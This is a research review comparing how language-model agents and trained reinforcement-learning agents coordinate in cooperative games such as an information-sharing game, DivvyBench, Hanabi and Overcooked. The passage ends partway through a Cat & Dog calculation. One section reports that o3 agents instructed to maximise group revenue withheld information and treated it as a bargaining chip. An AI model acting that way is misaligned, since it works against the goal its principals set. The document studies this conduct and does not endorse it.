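Yadav and colleagues designed their game to make cooperation as easy as possible. It has 100 pieces of information, and each of the ten agents starts with its own set. An agent that sends a piece also keeps it. Messages are free and unlimited, and the directory shows whom to ask. Each finished task earns $10,000 for the agent that submits it. If agent $i$ submits $x_{i,t}$ tasks in round $t$ and each pays $r$, its own revenue and the group's are

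$$R_i = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r\,x_{i,t}, \qquad W = \sum_{j=1}^{N} R_j.$$

Every agent is prompted to maximise the group revenue $W$. Sending a piece can raise $W$ but does not change the sender's own revenue $R_i$, a difference that Yadav and colleagues call the *instruction–utility gap*. An agent that cared only about its own revenue would have no reason to send or to withhold, so the game is not a social dilemma. An agent that follows the instruction should always send.

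Yadav and colleagues estimated the highest score an LLM team could reasonably reach by writing a program that requests every missing piece, answers every request and submits every task as soon as it can. A task normally takes two rounds, one to collect the pieces and one to submit, so ten agents with two tasks each at a time should finish about 200 tasks in 20 rounds (10 agents × 2 tasks × 10 two-round cycles). The program averaged 204 because copies of the pieces spread through the group during the game.

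Eight language models then played five games each, with all ten agents in a game running on the same model. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 161 tasks, or 79% of the ceiling. OpenAI's o3-mini reached 50%, while the more capable o3 reached only 17%.

A low score could mean that agents withheld information, asked too few partners, or forgot to submit finished tasks. To separate these explanations, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. When a program sends all the requests, a low score suggests that agents are not sharing. When it answers all the requests, agents can't withhold anything, so a low score suggests that they are bad at asking or submitting. The table gives the results as percentages of the 204-task ceiling. Its last two columns show the results after adding an explicit protocol or a small bonus for sharing.

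| Model | Instruction only | Requests automated | Replies automated | Protocol added | Bonus added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 | 81 | 80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 | 69 | 62 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 | 63 | 60 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 70 | 75 | 82 | 67 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 | 77 | 67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 86 | 26 | 37 | 33 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 | 31 | 49 |
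| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 30 | 14 | 10 | 7 |

The two clearest cases are o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. o3 did almost perfectly when the program answered its requests, so it could ask and submit, but it scored only 15% when its teammates had to rely on it to share. Flash shared readily and scored 86% when the program made the requests, but it was poor at making requests itself.

The notes that agents wrote before acting support this reading of o3. Yadav and colleagues searched them for phrases about withholding information or using it as leverage, and found such phrases in 39% of o3's notes and in none from Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. One o3 agent described a piece as "a great bargaining chip". A model's written reasoning may not be the cause of its action, but these notes match what o3 did.

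Yadav and colleagues also classify o3-mini's failure as one of cooperation, but the evidence for this is weaker. In the ordinary game, o3-mini answered 95% of requests, and only 0.1% of its notes contained language about withholding. When the program took over the requests, o3-mini's score fell from 50% to 17%. It answered only 77% of requests, and the share of tasks it submitted among those it was able to finish fell from 95% to 61%. Automating the requests evidently disrupted more than its willingness to share. The test therefore does not cleanly isolate cooperation, because agents still have to submit their own tasks while the program makes requests for them.

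The protocol had three instructions: request all the information you need from the agents who have it, send information to those who ask, and submit tasks as soon as you can. It nearly doubled the scores of GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-R1. These models had already received the goal, so much of their difficulty was in turning the goal into the right actions.

The bonus paid a sender $1,000 for each piece it shared, a tenth of the value of a task. It almost tripled o3's output, from 34 tasks to 100, though it could influence o3 only through the text in its prompt. The protocol contained a plainer reminder to share but raised o3's output only to 63 tasks, so the prospect of individual gain seems to have mattered to o3, beyond any reminder the bonus gave. GPT-5-mini, which had also looked unwilling in the automated tests, gained more from the protocol than from the bonus. A model's result in those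 tests therefore doesn't reliably predict which remedy will work best.

Yadav and colleagues describe the agents' talk of trade as spontaneous because the game has no market. But the prompt places the agents in a company and includes a revenue board showing how many dollars each has earned, which may well suggest competition. In another version, the prompt omitted the revenue board, the public notices and the agents' own earlier notes. GPT-5-mini's output rose by 49% and o3-mini's by 29%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell by 15%, although its results varied so much between games that the drop could be chance. Because this version removed all three kinds of information together, the experiment can't isolate the revenue board's effect.

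The instruction was nearly enough for Gemini 2.5 Pro but was a poor substitute for a reward for o3. Training on $W$ would make an agent less likely to withhold pieces over many games, but a prompted o3 agent gets no such correction when it withholds one.

The paper's data show no general trend between capability and cooperation, although its title suggests that more capable models might cooperate less. Across the eight models, the correlation between team score and a popular rating of general ability was 0.16. With so few models, a correlation would have to be around 0.7 to be distinguishable from chance. The results do show that a capable model can cooperate badly. In a different game, where agents harvest a shared resource that regrows, van Erven and colleagues, in *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, found that models trained for reasoning did better than general-purpose models of similar size.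 Newer models also depended less on having the limits stated explicitly.

### Results from newer models

All eight models in Yadav and colleagues' experiment date from 2025, and their developers have since replaced them. Nobody appears to have published a rerun with the newer models, so the scores above shouldn't be taken as estimates for current models. Other experiments show that the newer models still have trouble working together.

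Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents cooperate efficiently when they can treat each other as tools, with a clear request and a clear result, but have trouble when they must work as long-lived peers with their own goals and no fixed hierarchy. 冷眸 (2026), in *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？*, a Chinese-language account of the same research, adds that most groups struggled to reach the right conclusion when each member held only part of the evidence. The best result was about 85%, below that of a single agent with all the evidence.

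Paliskara and colleagues tested frontier models in four simulated everyday settings where several users had to share something, such as a budget. In all four, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Naming a team leader and stating the priorities clearly helped agents share a budget, but the best remedy varied between settings. These agents represented different people, so their difficulties can't be attributed to coordination alone.

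i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026) reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has also documented agents that gave up their own chance of completing a task to benefit the group. These cases show that such behaviour is possible but not how common it is.

### When all the agents are copies

Designers often run every agent on a team with the same model, as Yadav and colleagues did. The agents then tend to reason alike, which helps when they need to make the same choice but makes it harder for them to make different ones. Yuan and colleagues call this difficulty the *symmetry trap* and built a test environment, DivvyBench, to isolate it.

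In one version, two robots have to clear eight coloured balls from a table within ten steps. At each step, both choose a ball at the same time, without exchanging messages. Exactly one robot must reach for a light ball, because if both do, they collide and get nothing. A heavy ball needs both robots. Two other versions keep the same rules but replace the balls with areas for drones to survey or places in a home to search.

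Suppose that $N$ agents each choose one of $K$ targets, independently and with the same probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_K$. Two agents collide with probability $\sum_k p_k^2$, which is smallest when every target is equally likely. The same holds for larger teams, so the best possible chance that all the agents choose different targets is

$$\max_p P(\text{all different}) = \prod_{n=1}^{N-1}\left(1 - \frac{n}{K}\right).$$

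The product comes from letting the agents choose one after another. The second has to avoid one target, the third has to avoid two, and so on. With two agents and eight light balls, the chance is at most 7/8. If they succeed, six balls remain and the limit falls to 5/6, then to 3/4 and 1/2. The chance of clearing the table in four steps, without a single collision, is therefore at most

$$\tfrac{7}{8} \times \tfrac{5}{6} \times \tfrac{3}{4} \times \tfrac{1}{2} \approx 0.27.$$

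With five agents and eight balls, even the first step succeeds at most 21% of the time. This limit does not apply to heavy balls, because both agents agree every time if they always choose the first ball on the list.

The ten-step budget leaves room for six wasted steps, so this bound doesn't explain why language models fail the test. Two robots that picked uniformly at random from the remaining light balls would clear the table in time in about 98% of games. Two copies of Qwen3.5-35B, the main model in the study, did so in only 41% when they simply reasoned about the scene and acted. Language models don't spread their choices evenly, so both copies favor the same ball, and after a collision they tend to switch in the same way. Yuan and colleagues also ran the model at temperature zero, where it always chooses the most likely next token. In the ball version, two copies with identical prompts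 never cleared the table at this setting.

### Why predicting a copy of oneself does not help much

An agent that can predict which ball its partner will choose can take another, but this use of theory of mind doesn't solve the problem if both agents think one step further ahead. Suppose the red ball stands out to both robots. Each predicts that the other will take red, so both reach for blue and collide.

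In the experiments, agents that predicted their partners' choices guessed the right light ball only 34% of the time on the first step. Accuracy was 31% on later steps, so seeing what the partner had done earlier didn't help. Accuracy was about 92% with heavy balls, but the agents could usually agree on those without a prediction.

| How the agents chose | Light balls | Heavy balls | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
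| Reasoning about the scene only | 41% | 97% | 57% |
| Predicting the partner | 73% | 87% | 54% |
| Rejecting arbitrary conventions | 57% | 67% | 36% |
| Theory of Scene | 99% | 100% | 99% |

The table shows the percentage of games in which the pair took all eight targets in time, averaged over the three versions. Prediction raised the success rate with light balls. The model chooses its words partly at random, so the two copies don't always make the same prediction, and even a wrong prediction can send them to different balls. The same variation is harmful with heavy balls, because the agents may guess different meeting places if several balls look equally obvious.

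### How public roles help

Yuan and colleagues propose *Theory of Scene*, which replaces the prediction with a rule that both agents can apply to what they see. Each agent has a public role, here Leader or Follower. It first decides whether the roles already divide the work, then what each target requires. If targets need every agent, all the agents go to the first such target in a common order. If targets can take only one agent each, the agents divide them by role, so the Leader might take the first light ball in the order and the Follower the second. When a task has successive stages, such as chopping and then cooking, each agent works on the stage for its role.

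Role labels help only if the agents also have a rule for acting on them. When agents at temperature zero received the labels Leader and Follower without the dividing rule, they cleared no tables of light balls. With the rule but without distinct labels, they succeeded in 0.7% of light-target games. The success rate rose to 93% when they had both the rule and the labels "A0" and "A1", and to 100% when the labels were Leader and Follower. Both pairs of labels distinguish the agents equally well, so the difference between the two rates must come from what the words suggest to the model.

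The labels serve the same purpose as the identity numbers of MARL agents that share one network. Those agents learn how to use their numbers from reward, whereas in *Theory of Scene* the designer explains most of this in the prompt. All the prompted agents also receive the same wording, which amounts to an agreement made before the game. The high scores therefore don't show that they can work out a division of labour with a new partner without a prior agreement.

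Yuan and colleagues also gave the roles and targets that their rule identified to agents that still chose what to do by predicting their partners. Success with light balls rose from 73% to 89%, but with heavy balls it fell from 87% to 69%. Even with the same information about the scene, each agent acted on its own guess about the other, and the guesses didn't always match.

The method worked on all four models in the study, but these were fairly small, with 9 to 35 billion parameters, and the main model ran with its extended reasoning turned off. Each version also used the same eight targets in every game, so repeated games differed only in the random sampling of the models' replies. The random strategy described earlier would do almost as well in these games. If the robots always took the first heavy ball together and then chose at random among the light ones, they would finish the mixture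 in time in about 95% of games. Roles improve on this strategy mostly by wasting fewer steps, which would matter more under a tighter step limit.

Another experiment shows how much the agents' agreement can depend on small details of the prompt. Yuan and colleagues showed one of the two agents the list of targets in reverse order and told both that their orders might differ. Agents that only reasoned about the scene then succeeded in 95% of the light-target games, up from 41%, but in none of the heavy-target games, down from 97%, because each agent chose from the top of its own list. Agents using *Theory of Scene* still succeeded in 99% of the light-target games and 93% of the heavy-target games. They often sorted the targets by name, which gave both agents the same order again.

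## Which kind plays better on the same cooperative games?

In published tests, MARL agents play Hanabi much better than prompted language models do, but language models have often matched or beaten MARL agents in Overcooked. The evidence comes from a few studies, and the two kinds of agent rarely faced exactly the same task.

### An early comparison

Agashe and colleagues tested both kinds of agent on both games in a study first posted in 2023 and published in 2025. Their strongest language model was GPT-4-turbo, which is now far behind the leading models, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

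In Overcooked, every agent cooked with a partner of its own type. The two trained agents came from Carroll and colleagues' 2019 work. One learned by self-play with PPO, and the other by population-based training (PBT), in which agents practise within a varied group. GPT-4-turbo scored highest in three of the five kitchens, with 260 in Asymmetric Advantages, 180 in Forced Coordination (against 169.5 for PBT) and 160 in Counter Circuit (against 140.1). The better of the two trained agents scored higher than GPT-4-turbo in the other two, with 216.9 to 173.3 in Cramped Room and 190.8 to 140 in Coordination Ring.

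Each soup is worth 20 points, so GPT-4-turbo won Forced Coordination by half a soup per game and Counter Circuit by one soup per game. Its averages and error margins appear to come from only three games per kitchen. For example, scores of 160, 180 and 180 would give its 173.3 ± 6.7 in Cramped Room. With so few games, chance could easily explain the two narrow wins.

The language model also had help moving around. Its prompt listed how many steps away each onion, plate and pot was, and whether the partner was in the way. The model chose a whole task, such as picking up an onion, and an ordinary program worked out the individual moves. The trained agents had to choose every step themselves.

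In two-player Hanabi, the trained agents scored far higher than the prompted language models. With familiar partners, the Bayesian Action Decoder scored 23.92 out of 25, the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD) scored 24.01 and off-belief learning (OBL) scored 24.10. GPT-4-turbo scored 13.33 and GPT-4o 8.33, while two weaker models scored less than 2.

GPT-4-turbo needed the scaffold to reach even 13.33. The prompt listed the cards that could go on each stack next, because language models often miscounted. With only that help, the model scored 4.33 and lost all three lives in every game, which would count as zero under the published rules. Asking it to check that its move was legal and safe raised the score to 10.33. Asking it first to interpret its partner's last move and consider what the partner needed to know raised the score to 13.33.

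### Are language models robust to new partners?

Agashe and colleagues also paired GPT-4-turbo and SAD with two OBL agents that neither had met. Each pairing played three games.

| Agent | With its own kind | With OBL level 1 | With OBL level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.7 | 11.3 | 8.0 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 13.7 | 15.0 | 12.0 |

They conclude that language-model agents are robust to unseen partners, but the evidence for this is weak. With the level-1 partner, GPT-4-turbo scored 15.0 and SAD scored 11.3, with error margins of 2.9 and 4.0 points, so the difference could be chance. The result with the level-4 partner is more reliable, since both margins were below 1 point.

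Another, simpler explanation for GPT-4-turbo's steady score is its new partner's skill. The OBL agent that replaced the second copy of GPT-4-turbo was unfamiliar but far better at Hanabi, which may have made up for points the pair lost through misunderstandings. GPT-4-turbo also had fewer points to lose, because it started 10 points below SAD, and it had no conventions from practice that a new partner might not share.

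SAD was a weak baseline for this test because its designers trained it only to score well with copies of itself. Its sharp drop in score with unfamiliar partners was therefore expected, and doesn't show that language models play better with such partners than MARL agents trained for that purpose.

The Overcooked version of the test includes such an agent. The partners were networks trained to imitate recorded human players, and GPT-4-turbo played a single game from each starting position. It scored higher than an agent trained alongside a human imitation in nine of ten positions. Compared with hidden-utility self-play, a method designed for unfamiliar human partners, it scored higher in one of the six positions with results for both, tied in one and scored lower in four. GPT-4-turbo's prompt also stated that it and its partner had agreed on certain conventions, although there was no such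 agreement.

### Overcooked with a common set of partners

A later study, *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), gives a better comparison. It paired each agent with the same pool of five MARL agents and one agent that imitates humans. Each pair played five games in each role. Agents from the pool were not paired with themselves, so the set of partners differed slightly between agents.

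The MARL agents were trained by plain self-play, by PBT or by one of three methods for unfamiliar partners. The prompted agents included ProAgent, a text agent that prompts a language model to infer its partner's intention and choose the next task. Zhang and colleagues also built a code agent, for which GPT-4o writes a program of if-then rules that predicts what the partner will do and picks a complementary task. In each of ten rounds, the program plays practice games with one partner, and GPT-4o reads a record of the games and rewrites the rules that seem to have caused problems. The system keeps the new version only if it scores at least as well as the old one. Unlike most prompted agents, the code agent therefore improves through practice, although GPT-4o's weights never change.

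The table shows scores averaged over the two roles. Its first column gives the score of the best of the five MARL agents, chosen separately for each kitchen, which favours the MARL agents.

| Kitchen | Best MARL agent | ProAgent | GPT-4o program, first draft | GPT-4o program, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 173 | 170 | 162 | 181 |
| Coordination Ring | 147 | 147 | 151 | 164 |
| Counter Circuit | 86 | 107 | 102 | 117 |
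| Asymmetric Advantages | 171 | 243 | 243 | 257 |
| Forced Coordination | 41 | 45 | 51 | 49 |

Standard deviations ranged from about 15 to more than 70 points, so the small differences mean little. The gaps in Counter Circuit and Asymmetric Advantages are much larger. In both kitchens, even the first draft, which GPT-4o wrote before any practice games, beat every MARL agent.

*CausalPlan* (Nguyen, Do and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern using the smaller, freely downloadable Llama-70B, with three seeds. Its agent beat the same five types of MARL agent in Asymmetric Advantages (258.7 against 185.3 for the best of them), Counter Circuit (112.6 against 90.6) and Forced Coordination (53.9 against 44.6). It lost in Cramped Room (172.7 against 194.0) and narrowly in Coordination Ring (156.6 against 160.7).

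This agent combined a prompted language model with a table learned from recorded games. Language models, especially small ones, often propose impossible actions, such as putting an onion in the pot before picking one up. Nguyen and colleagues therefore adjusted the model's choices using the table, which captures which actions make sense in which situations. The table raised Llama-70B's scores by about 22% on average, so the model alone would probably have done worse in the comparison with the trained agents.

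The two studies are not independent evidence, because they share most of their trained opponents and both use the ProAgent scaffold. Still, the pattern across kitchens is consistent with the earlier results. Language-model agents do best in Asymmetric Advantages and Counter Circuit, where Zhang and colleagues say good play needs a stable division of work. A model can plausibly infer such a division from a description of the kitchen. MARL agents remain competitive in Cramped Room and Coordination Ring, where practice at moving around a partner should help.

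Some newer cooking tests don't address this comparison. In *DuoCook* (2026), one model controls both cooks, so there is no independent partner. In the open kitchen that Yuan and colleagues used, every method delivered a dish in almost every game, so they had to compare the methods by how many dishes each delivered in 50 steps.

### Seventeen language models play Hanabi

*Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest Hanabi test of language models. It tested 17 models in teams of two to five players, each team made up of copies of one model. With a given scaffold, most models played 40 games, using the same ten shuffles of the deck at each team size. Teams that lost their last life kept their points.

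The study compares three scaffolds:

- *Watson* gives the agent the visible cards, the state of the game and what each player has learned directly from hints.
- *Sherlock* adds a list of every colour and rank each card could still have, which the game software works out. It also gives general strategy advice and tells the agent to calculate probabilities before it moves.
- *Mycroft* removes the software's deductions. The agent has to write its own notes on what each player knows, and it receives those notes again on its next turn.

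With Watson, models trained to reason at length before answering generally scored above 13, and the others scored below 10. Sherlock widened this difference. It raised the scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-3-mini by about 2.7 points on average and o4-mini's by only 0.6. Most of the other models scored lower with Sherlock. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 4.1 points and Grok-3 lost 3.9. Ramesh and colleagues found that the probability instructions often confused these models, and many of their teams ran out of lives early.

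It is unclear which part of Sherlock helped. In a smaller experiment, Grok-3-mini played one five-player shuffle ten times with each of several prompts. It averaged 12.2 with Watson and 14.5 with the prompt from another benchmark, SPIN-Bench, which also lists each card's possible identities. The score rose to 15.4 when Ramesh and colleagues deleted that list, and was 16.1 with Sherlock. The advice and the instruction to calculate may therefore have mattered more than the list, although one shuffle is weak evidence.

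All four models tested with Mycroft scored lower than they did with Sherlock. o3 lost about 1.2 points, Grok-3-mini 2.1, and o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 3.7 each. A language-model judge compared the notes of two of these models with the true state of the game and found frequent errors in both, with more in o4-mini's.

The best language models averaged roughly 15 to 18 points. Trained agents that also search ahead during play score above 23. R3D2, a trained agent that reads the game as text, scores at least 20 with two to four players and about 18 with five. Ramesh and colleagues report that experienced human players score about 18 to 23. The best language models' scores would rank near the 25th percentile of 80,699 human games from BoardGameGeek. Players log these games themselves, so the collection may contain more good scores than a random sample.

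All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so we can't infer from their scores how well the leading models of late 2026 would play the full game. Hayler and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT-5.2, on their reduced version of Hanabi and report that the failures they saw in Cat & Dog persisted there.

### One model, three scores

A Hanabi score depends on the scaffold and the test as well as the model. SPIN-Bench reports a two-player score of 6 out of 25 for DeepSeek-R1. Ramesh and colleagues obtained 14.2 from the same model with Watson, their simplest prompt. They note that SPIN-Bench doesn't state how many games or which shuffles it used, so the difference is hard to explain.

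Liang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) provide a third figure in *LLM-HANABI*. They tested 14 models in five-player teams, with 30 to 50 games per model. DeepSeek-R1 scored highest, with 30.0 out of 100, equivalent to 7.5 out of 25. They list 26 rounds per game for this model. If a round is one player's turn, these games were much shorter than those in Ramesh and colleagues' study, where most models averaged more than 60 turns with Watson.

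The model's score varies by more than a factor of two across the three tests, which differ in team size, prompt and perhaps game length. A difference of 2 or 3 points between language models in separate studies may therefore not reflect any difference between the models. Even the model's best score, 14.2, is about 10 points below the trained agents' self-play scores.

### Mixed teams of language models

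Ramesh and colleagues also mixed models within teams, using the Mycroft scaffold. Teams of Grok-3-mini alone averaged 14.9 points and teams of o4-mini alone averaged 11.3. Teams with one Grok-3-mini player and the rest o4-mini scored between the two. Even in five-player teams, where Grok-3-mini took only a fifth of the turns, including it raised the score by about 1.7 points.

Self-play MARL agents don't show this pattern, as SAD's scores with the OBL agents illustrate. Ramesh and colleagues say that mixed-team performance "scales smoothly with model capability", but they tested only one pair of models and gave both the same instructions. We would also expect this result from players that rely little on private conventions.

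### Why the two games give opposite rankings

Agashe and colleagues attribute the reversal to what the players can see. An Overcooked player can usually choose a sensible task by looking at the kitchen, but a Hanabi player has to reason about its partner's hints.

*Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) offers some support for the first half of this explanation. Its language-model agent estimates how deeply a partner reasons about others. When it played Overcooked with a PBT agent, it put a weight of 55% or 80%, depending on the version, on the possibility that its partner did not model others at all. This suggests that an agent can learn to play Overcooked competently without much theory of mind.

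*The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) measures how much Hanabi players gain from reading more into a hint than its literal content. It calculates the chance that each played card would fail, given only the literal hints and the visible cards. Suppose hints have narrowed a card to red or blue and to ranks 2 to 5, and the red stack has reached 1 and the blue stack 3. If eight unseen cards fit the hints and three of them are playable (a red 2 and two blue 4s), the literal chance of failure is 5/8.

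By this measure, nearly a third of the cards that human pairs played in 425 online games should have failed, but only 5.3% did. The difference, about 26 percentage points, is the *convention gap*. Level-1 OBL agents, which read past moves literally, had a gap of only 1.6 points. The gap grew with each level and reached 21.7 points at level 5, where agents made plays that looked riskier on a literal reading but failed less often. Strong players, human or trained, evidently learn a great deal from a partner's choice of hint. Some of this needs no arbitrary convention, because a partner who prefers to point out playable cards also produces a gap.

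Liang and colleagues looked for the same skill in language models. They asked each player who gave a hint to state its reason, and asked the recipient to say what the hint meant. A language-model judge then scored how well the two answers matched. Across the 14 models, this score had a correlation of 0.76 with the game score. How well the hint-giver predicted the recipient's interpretation had a weaker correlation with the game score, 0.58. These correlations can't show that reading intentions causes better play, since a more capable model is likely to be better at both.

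Theory of mind is also only part of the difficulty. In Agashe and colleagues' experiment, checking moves added 6 points, twice as much as interpreting the partner did. Ramesh and colleagues saw some models play a green 5 on a stack that had reached only 2, reasoning that this would add three points. That mistake has nothing to do with a partner's beliefs. The losses with Mycroft likewise show that these models have trouble keeping track of the game, even before they try to interpret a partner.

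The comparison also depends on the choice of trained agents. Trained Hanabi agents already score about 24 out of 25, so a language model could at best roughly match them. The trained Overcooked agents left much more room for improvement, especially with unfamiliar partners, so a better MARL agent could change the ranking in that game.

### Time and cost per move

In Ramesh and colleagues' tests, a Hanabi game typically took at least 60 turns, each requiring at least one call to a language model. A MARL agent would need to run only its own small network. The researchers allowed Gemini 2.5 Pro up to 20,000 tokens, or word fragments, of reasoning per move, or up to 1.2 million in a 60-turn game.

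Making more model calls per move did not reliably improve scores. In one experiment, Grok-3-mini proposed five moves and then chose among them, which took six calls per turn, or at least 360 per game. This raised the average score by about 1.5 points with Watson at most team sizes, but by only 0.1 with Sherlock.

The simulated games pause until the model answers, so delays don't reduce its score, but a person playing in real time can't wait like that. Agashe and colleagues considered their language-model agents too slow for real-time use, and Zhang and colleagues left ProAgent out of their tests with human players because of such delays.

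Their GPT-4o program avoids most of the delay because it needs no language model once it is finished. It took 97.1% less time per decision than the average of ProAgent and a version of CausalPlan. It also used 77.7% fewer model calls, counting the calls needed to write and revise the program. Its average score was higher than ProAgent's in all five kitchens, though ProAgent had no practice games to learn from.

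## Can either kind work with a partner it has never met?

For their other-play study, Hu and colleagues used the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD) to train twelve Hanabi agents that differed only in random seed and network details. Each agent scored about 24 points out of 25 with a copy of itself, but pairs from separate training runs averaged 2.5. Changes to the training recovered most of this loss, at least when the new partner was trained with the same method.

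In *Continuous Coordination As a Realistic Scenario for Lifelong Learning*, Nekoei, Badrinaaraayanan and colleagues (2021) repeated the test and added partners trained with other methods. Their mixed group of 20 agents covered every training method in the study. The table gives average Hanabi scores from both studies.

| Training method | Hu: copy of itself | Hu: same method | Nekoei: copy of itself | Nekoei: same method | Nekoei: mixed group |
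|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 24.0 | 2.5 | 23.9 | 7.7 | 14.6 |
| SAD, other-play | 23.9 | 15.3 | 24.1 | 10.1 | 16.1 |
| SAD, card prediction | 24.1 | 17.7 | 23.6 | 21.0 | 18.5 |
| SAD, both additions | 24.1 | 22.1 | 23.4 | 21.2 | 17.8 |

Card prediction is an extra training task in which the network learns to predict facts about its own hidden cards, such as whether a card is playable. Hu and colleagues think it helps agents play with unfamiliar partners because it encourages them to act on what the hints and visible cards establish, and those facts are the same for any partner.

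Plain SAD agents did about twice as well with the mixed group as with other SAD agents, perhaps because many agents in the mixed group played less idiosyncratically than SAD does. The agents with both additions did worse with the mixed group instead. They lost about 2 points with partners from a separate run of the same method and another 3.5 with partners from the mixed group. A good score within one method therefore doesn't guarantee an equally good score with agents that someone else trained differently.

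Two designers who agree on a method will still write different code. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested whether this causes a further loss. They trained 176 other-play agents for Yokai, a cooperative game proposed as an alternative to Hanabi. The agents came from 22 versions of the training program, which differed in details such as network type and learning-rate schedule. After the team discarded 11 versions with poor self-play scores, agents from the same version averaged 4.89 together and agents from different versions averaged 4.85. This suggests that differences in code cause little further loss, at least for this method in this game. But a single team wrote all the versions, so they probably varied less than the work of separate teams would.

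### Training with more partners

An agent can also practise with various partners before it meets a stranger. Nekoei and colleagues took agents trained by independent Q-learning and gave them five new partners, one after another. The agents' average score with the mixed group rose from 8.2 to 16.3, while each agent's score with a copy of itself fell by 3 points. Practising with all five partners at once raised the mixed-group score to 17.9. An agent that had also learned to predict cards scored highest, at 19.2.

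Agents that practiced with one partner after another got worse at playing with the earlier ones, ending about 15 points below their best previous scores with them. Mixing in recorded games with those earlier partners reduced the loss to about 6.5 points.

According to *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, training with varied partners still often fails to prepare agents for new ones. The paper's method blocks some of a game's states during training. This creates virtual versions of the game, which expose the agent to a wider range of partners that play poorly. The paper reports that agents trained this way coordinate better than those trained with existing methods, including with human partners.

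Hu and colleagues also tested their agents with people. Twenty members of a board-game club, none of them experts, each played one game with the best other-play agent and one with a strong self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent, and lost all their lives in 45% of games with the first and 85% with the second. Training an agent to play with unfamiliar agents evidently made it easier for people to understand too, though it was still far from reliable.

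### Learning about a partner during play

The MARL agents above don't learn from a stranger while playing with it, though ad-hoc teamwork allows this and a person joining a new team would do it. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests methods meant to make such learning possible. In-context reinforcement learning trains a network on long records of play. At test time, the network receives the record of its games so far and is supposed to use it to improve, with no change to its weights.

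The study compares three such methods. Algorithm Distillation trains a network on the histories of agents that improved from random play to expert play with some partner, so that the network learns to continue the improvement. The Decision-Pretrained Transformer learns to predict an expert's next action from a sample of play. The third method, adapted from the AMAGO system, uses the same records but trains the network to maximise reward directly.

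The game was OvercookedV2, in which each cook sees only the nearby tiles, the recipe changes after each delivery, and a wrong dish loses points. The records held about 150 million steps per kitchen, with 80 partners trained by reinforcement learning. The test partners were programs with hand-written rules, ranging from ones that contributed almost nothing alone to ones that could run the kitchen without help.

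| Average score | Algorithm Distillation | Decision-Pretrained Transformer | AMAGO variant | Random moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New partners, familiar kitchens | 8.1 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 7.4 |
| New partners, new kitchens | 2.6 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 8.0 |

A random agent does this well because the strongest partner cooks by itself. In four of the six familiar kitchens, the team earned between 35 and 40 points when that partner worked with a random agent, and 40 when it worked with either of the first two methods. With the two weakest kinds of partner, both methods scored zero in the same four kitchens. These averages therefore depend more on the partner than on the agent being tested.

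Scores over time are better evidence. Each agent played 100 games with the same partner, and its scores stayed flat throughout. In one kitchen, with the weakest partner, Algorithm Distillation averaged −18.0 and the Decision-Pretrained Transformer −23.4, while random moves scored 0. It's hard to know how much a skilled agent could have earned with that partner, but one that learned anything from the penalties could at least have stopped delivering wrong dishes.

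Jing and colleagues tried using longer records, using larger networks and giving the network its partner's actions. Results improved a little in some settings, but none produced steady learning during play. Moving from trained partners to hand-written ones was a severe test, but they reached the same conclusion in additional checks with unseen trained partners.

### Nine small games for language models

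A prompted language model already learns from its context, which might make it better suited to working with unfamiliar partners. Hayler and colleagues tested this with short games that each isolate one coordination problem. They avoided elaborate scaffolds because independent developers would be unlikely to build the same one. The prompts told the model that its partner would be independent and that it should aim for a high score with such partners.

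Text agents choose each move in a separate reply. Two instances of GPT-5.2 played together in all nine games, as did two instances of Grok 4.1 Fast. Cost limited pairings of text agents from different models to Cat & Dog and a few other games. Code agents, which write a complete program before play, allowed more combinations. Five models each wrote six programs per game, and each program played with itself, with another program by the same model and with programs by other models.

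The table shows how often pairs of text agents failed, meaning they scored at or below a fixed threshold, such as 0 points in Cat & Dog.

| Game | Task | Grok 4.1 Fast | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat & Dog | Signal which animal is behind the wall | 53% | 9% |
| Ad-Hoc Conventions | Play ten rounds of a similar signalling game | 4% | 16% |
| Ad-Hoc Conventions, permuted | The same, but the sender can't see which signal its button shows | 8% | 14% |
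| Tiny Hanabi | Signal a hidden card; only one rule is best | 23% | 10% |
| Tiny Hanabi Fixed | The same, with two equally good rules | 21% | 20% |
| Brittle Bridge | Cross a bridge that breaks if both stay on it | 14% | 10% |
| Narrow Tunnel | Swap ends through a gap with room for one | 0% | 2% |
| Matrix Game | Choose a row and a column that meet at a paying cell | 34% | 22% |
| Permuted Levers | Match levers over ten rounds, with numbers scrambled for each player | 2% | 2% |

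Hayler and colleagues consider failure rates high in all the games except Narrow Tunnel and Permuted Levers. Calling Grok's 4% in Ad-Hoc Conventions high is harsh, but the description fits most of the other rates. The games are tiny, the prompt contains the complete rules, and both players were running the same model.

### The choice in Cat & Dog

Alice's choice between the free lamp and the wall depends on the probability $p$ that Bob reads the lamp correctly. A right guess earns 10 points and a wrong one costs 10, so the signal is worth

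$$10p - 10(1-p) = 20p - 10.$$

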